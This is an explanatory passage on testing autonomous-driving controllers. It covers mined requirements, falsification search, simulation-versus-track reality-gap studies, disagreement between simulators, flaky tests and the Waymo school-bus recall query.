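Engineers can also derive a requirement from data. In the simplest form of requirement mining, they write a template with a missing number, such as "always (distance ≥ *c*)", and collect runs they consider acceptable. A program then finds the largest *c* that every run satisfies, which is the smallest distance in any run.

The mined value of *c* depends heavily on which runs the engineers accept. Fremont's team drove 15 track runs of tests that had been safe in simulation. Mining *c* from all 15 gives 1.94 m, because one was a near miss. The run that hit the dummy had a smallest distance of 2.06 m, so it would satisfy this requirement. Using only the five runs of the two safest tests gives 2.79 m, which is close to the handwritten limit, and the run that hit the dummy would violate it.

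Falsification can help to refine a mined requirement:

1. A program mines the tightest requirement from the runs collected so far.
2. A search looks for a run that breaks it.
3. An engineer examines the counterexample. If the behaviour is acceptable, the run joins the collection and the program mines again. If not, the engineer has found a fault in the controller.
4. The process stops when the search uses up its budget without finding a counterexample.

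The third step needs a person. If the program accepted every counterexample automatically, the final requirement would describe what the controller does, including its faults.

Sometimes the template itself has to change. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) test an emergency braking scenario in which closeness to a pedestrian counts as a failure only while the car is moving:

always (distance ≥ 1 or speed = 0)

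Under this version of the requirement, a pedestrian walking past a stationary car is not a failure. Neither is a car stopping on a railway crossing, so the engineer may need another requirement to rule that out. In the motorway scenario, a car fails if it comes within 0.5 m of another vehicle or misses its goal area by more than 2 m. The failure count therefore includes both near-collisions and cautious cars that give up a lane change.

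### Does inspection avoid the problem?

An engineer can inspect a network without writing a formal requirement first. Suppose a heat map shows that a braking network responds to the white stripes of a pedestrian crossing as well as to the pedestrian. No specification mentions stripes, so a falsification search would not report this.

Someone still has to decide whether the cue is bad. Crosswalk stripes are a good reason to slow down, but a network that brakes only when it sees them will ignore a person crossing elsewhere. To call this a fault, the engineer has to rely on an unwritten requirement about what the car should do. The CoinRun agents posed the same problem, because a feature that responds to coins looks harmless until someone asks what the agent is pursuing.

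Missing features are harder to notice than irrelevant ones. If a network ignores the stop arms on school buses, a list of what it responds to won't include them, and an engineer will notice the gap only by looking for it. Traditional controllers are easier to check for such gaps because their limit-enforcing blocks record some of the designers' requirements. Yusuf and Gaaloul found these blocks largely missing from AI-enabled controllers.

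Once an engineer suspects that the controller relies on a particular cue, falsification becomes useful again. The engineer could remove the stripes from the simulated road and repeat the search to test whether relying on them causes collisions.

### How many simulated failures happen on a real vehicle?

A simulator can miss real failures or report failures that do not happen in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first error false confidence and the second a false alarm. It reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests, of which only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as sensor data and safety outcomes together.

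Fremont's team simulated 1,294 versions of their crossing, and 2% broke the requirement. They ran seven of these tests on the track: two that had failed in simulation, three that had passed but were close to failing tests, and two that had passed, as had the tests close to them. The failing tests broke the requirement in 5 of 8 track runs, including the collision, and the passing tests satisfied it in 14 of 15. The search therefore picked out tests worth running, although with only eight runs, the true rate at which simulated failures recur on the track could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

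Track testing takes a lot of labor. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. The track tests were also an imperfect reference, because a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown timer ran out.

Smaller vehicles allow more physical tests. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a 1:16 scale car with a simulated copy. Three types of lane-keeping network each drove a lap in both settings under 95 kinds and strengths of image corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, giving 285 pairs of tests. The outcome was equally severe in 58% of pairs, worse on the physical car in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. Of the 86 tests that passed in simulation, 25 failed on the physical car. The published totals imply that roughly nine in ten tests that failed in simulation also failed on the physical car, but the corruptions were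 harsh enough to make most physical tests fail anyway.

Attacks designed with access to the network showed the opposite pattern. The researchers calculated a small disturbance to add to every camera image so that the car would steer the wrong way. The result was worse in simulation in 16 of 36 pairs, and worse on the physical car in none. The researchers suggest that clean, predictable simulated images are easier to attack. They trained separate networks on real and simulated images, so some of the differences in all these comparisons may come from the networks rather than the environment.

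In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) used the same driving systems throughout and added two intermediate set-ups. In one, a physical car moves around a room but receives only simulated sensor data. In the other, the car receives real sensor data with simulated objects inserted. The table shows the share of runs that failed.

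| Driving system and course | Simulation | Physical car, simulated sensors | Physical car, mixed sensor data | Fully physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, obstacle on a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
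| Modular system, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Simulation underestimated the camera network's performance on one of the two difficult courses and overestimated it on the other. The network had trained only on real images, which may explain why it failed on simulated ones. The modular system finds obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them. When the researchers gave its planner the exact obstacle positions, the physical car completed all eight runs on the bend, so the failures came from perception, which worked better in simulation than on the physical car.

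Mixed sensor data reproduced the physical failure rate in every row. But producing it requires a real car moving in real time, so it suits a final check of a few dozen tests better than a search through thousands.

#### When two simulators disagree

A tester without a physical vehicle can compare simulators instead. Sorokin's team ran 592 scenarios on two driving systems, each in a fast, simple simulator and a slower, detailed one. The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one system and 62.3% for the other, mostly on passes. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. The paper gives contradictory figures for which simulator misses more failures, but whichever are correct, a failure in one simulator recurred in the other at most about a quarter of the time.

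The team trained a classifier to predict when the simulators would agree, and ran the slower, detailed simulator only when the classifier predicted a disagreement. In the same time, this search found 2.1 times as many failures as one that always used the detailed simulator. It also missed some failures. When the researchers took a sample of tests that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% of the emergency braking tests and 16% of the motorway tests failed.

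*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) prioritizes tests on which simulators agree because these are more likely to be reliable, which should reduce false alarms. But if simulators agree on failures as rarely as Sorokin's did, the rule could set aside most failures, including real ones that only the more accurate simulator reproduces. Two simulators can also agree because they leave out the same thing. Practitioners from nine companies told Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, that they combine simulation with hardware, track and road tests. One explained that software simulation can't expose hardware failures or communication delays.

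### The same test, a different result

A counterexample is convincing because anyone with the same simulator can rerun it, but the result may change from one run to the next. Software engineers call such a test flaky. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, describes repeatable runs as a key assumption of simulation-based testing.

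Estimates of how often this assumption fails vary. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites earlier work in which one-third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky.

Timing is a common reason why identical inputs lead to different outcomes. For a mobile robot with a neural network controller, *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists varying computation times and communication delays among the causes. Fremont's simulator was deterministic, yet five simulations of the same test produced five different trajectories because of Apollo or its connection to the simulator. The physical runs varied more. In one test, the smallest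 distance to the pedestrian was 4.8 m in simulation and between 3.4 and 14.4 m over five track runs.

Flakiness affects how a tester should interpret search results. Suppose a search tries 1,000 inputs, and each has a 1% chance of failing because of timing alone. The search will report about ten counterexamples, and if the tester reruns each one once, there is about a 90% chance that none fails again. A tester who discards them all as errors will miss a real failure rate of 1%, while one who assumes each input caused its failure will have an engineer look for ten faults that don't exist.

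Repeating each test several times helps separate these cases. An input that causes a failure in 30% of runs has a 70% chance of passing a single rerun, but a 97% chance of failing at least once in ten. However, if every test is run ten times, the same number of runs covers only a tenth as many inputs.

### Inspection on simulated inputs

Activations depend on the input, so inspection with simulated images has the same gap. The camera network in the unfamiliar room, for example, had driven perfectly in simulation, so an engineer inspecting activations from those runs would have found no failure to explain. The engineer would have needed images from the real room to see whether the network was reacting to the background.

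Stocco and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout to measure the network's uncertainty about its steering, both in simulation and on the physical car. Uncertainty was generally higher on the physical car, so an alarm threshold set in simulation might be wrong there. It was still useful for ranking tests. Of the 86 tests that passed in simulation, 42 had above-median uncertainty, and these included 21 of the 25 that failed on the physical car. A random choice of 42 tests would have included about 12 of those failures.

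One advantage of inspection here is that engineers can feed recorded road images into a network without building a simulator. But the recordings must include the rare situation, and they can't show how the car's actions would have changed what it saw next.

### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around such a bus. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the regulator's filing, reports that Waymo told NHTSA it had finished updating the software on all affected cars on 17 November 2025. Waymo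 filed a formal recall on 10 December, which covered 3,067 vehicles according to Wilson (2026), *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*.

The update does not seem to have ended the problem. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate. It stated that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, but the total is hidden in the public filing. Nobody can calculate how much the update helped without also knowing how often the cars met stopped buses before and after it. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*), but incidents may have occurred without a citation.

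A written requirement could have exposed the failure, but only one about school buses. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its ...*, so a search for collisions might have found nothing. The details of the rule matter too. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, describes a defect that could make cars pass a bus after first slowing or stopping. A requirement to stop within a few seconds of the signals coming on would accept a car that stops and then drives past. A better version is

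always not (signals on and car moving past the bus)

Even this rule has a harmless exception, since the bus driver may switch on the signals when the car is already halfway past.

The scenario matters as much as the rule. A simulation would miss this failure if it left out the lights and the stop arm or ended as soon as the car stopped. The reports on the query do not establish which scenarios Waymo simulated before or after the update.

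Whether an internal check would have helped depends on the cause, which NHTSA has not yet determined. If the network had failed to recognise the signals, a probe for "signals on" might have revealed it. If it had recognised them but treated the bus as a parked vehicle to drive around, the same probe would have shown no problem. An engineer would then have had to change the activations and see whether the car stayed stopped.

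The track collision in Fremont's experiment allows a firmer answer, because the researchers had both the requirement and the logs. Their search had flagged the test in simulation, and a replay of the track data showed that Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. They attributed another of the six breaches to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path and the other four to planning that alternated between giving way and going ahead. They did not need to read any activations, because Apollo records the output of perception, prediction and planning separately, which an end-to-end network may not do.
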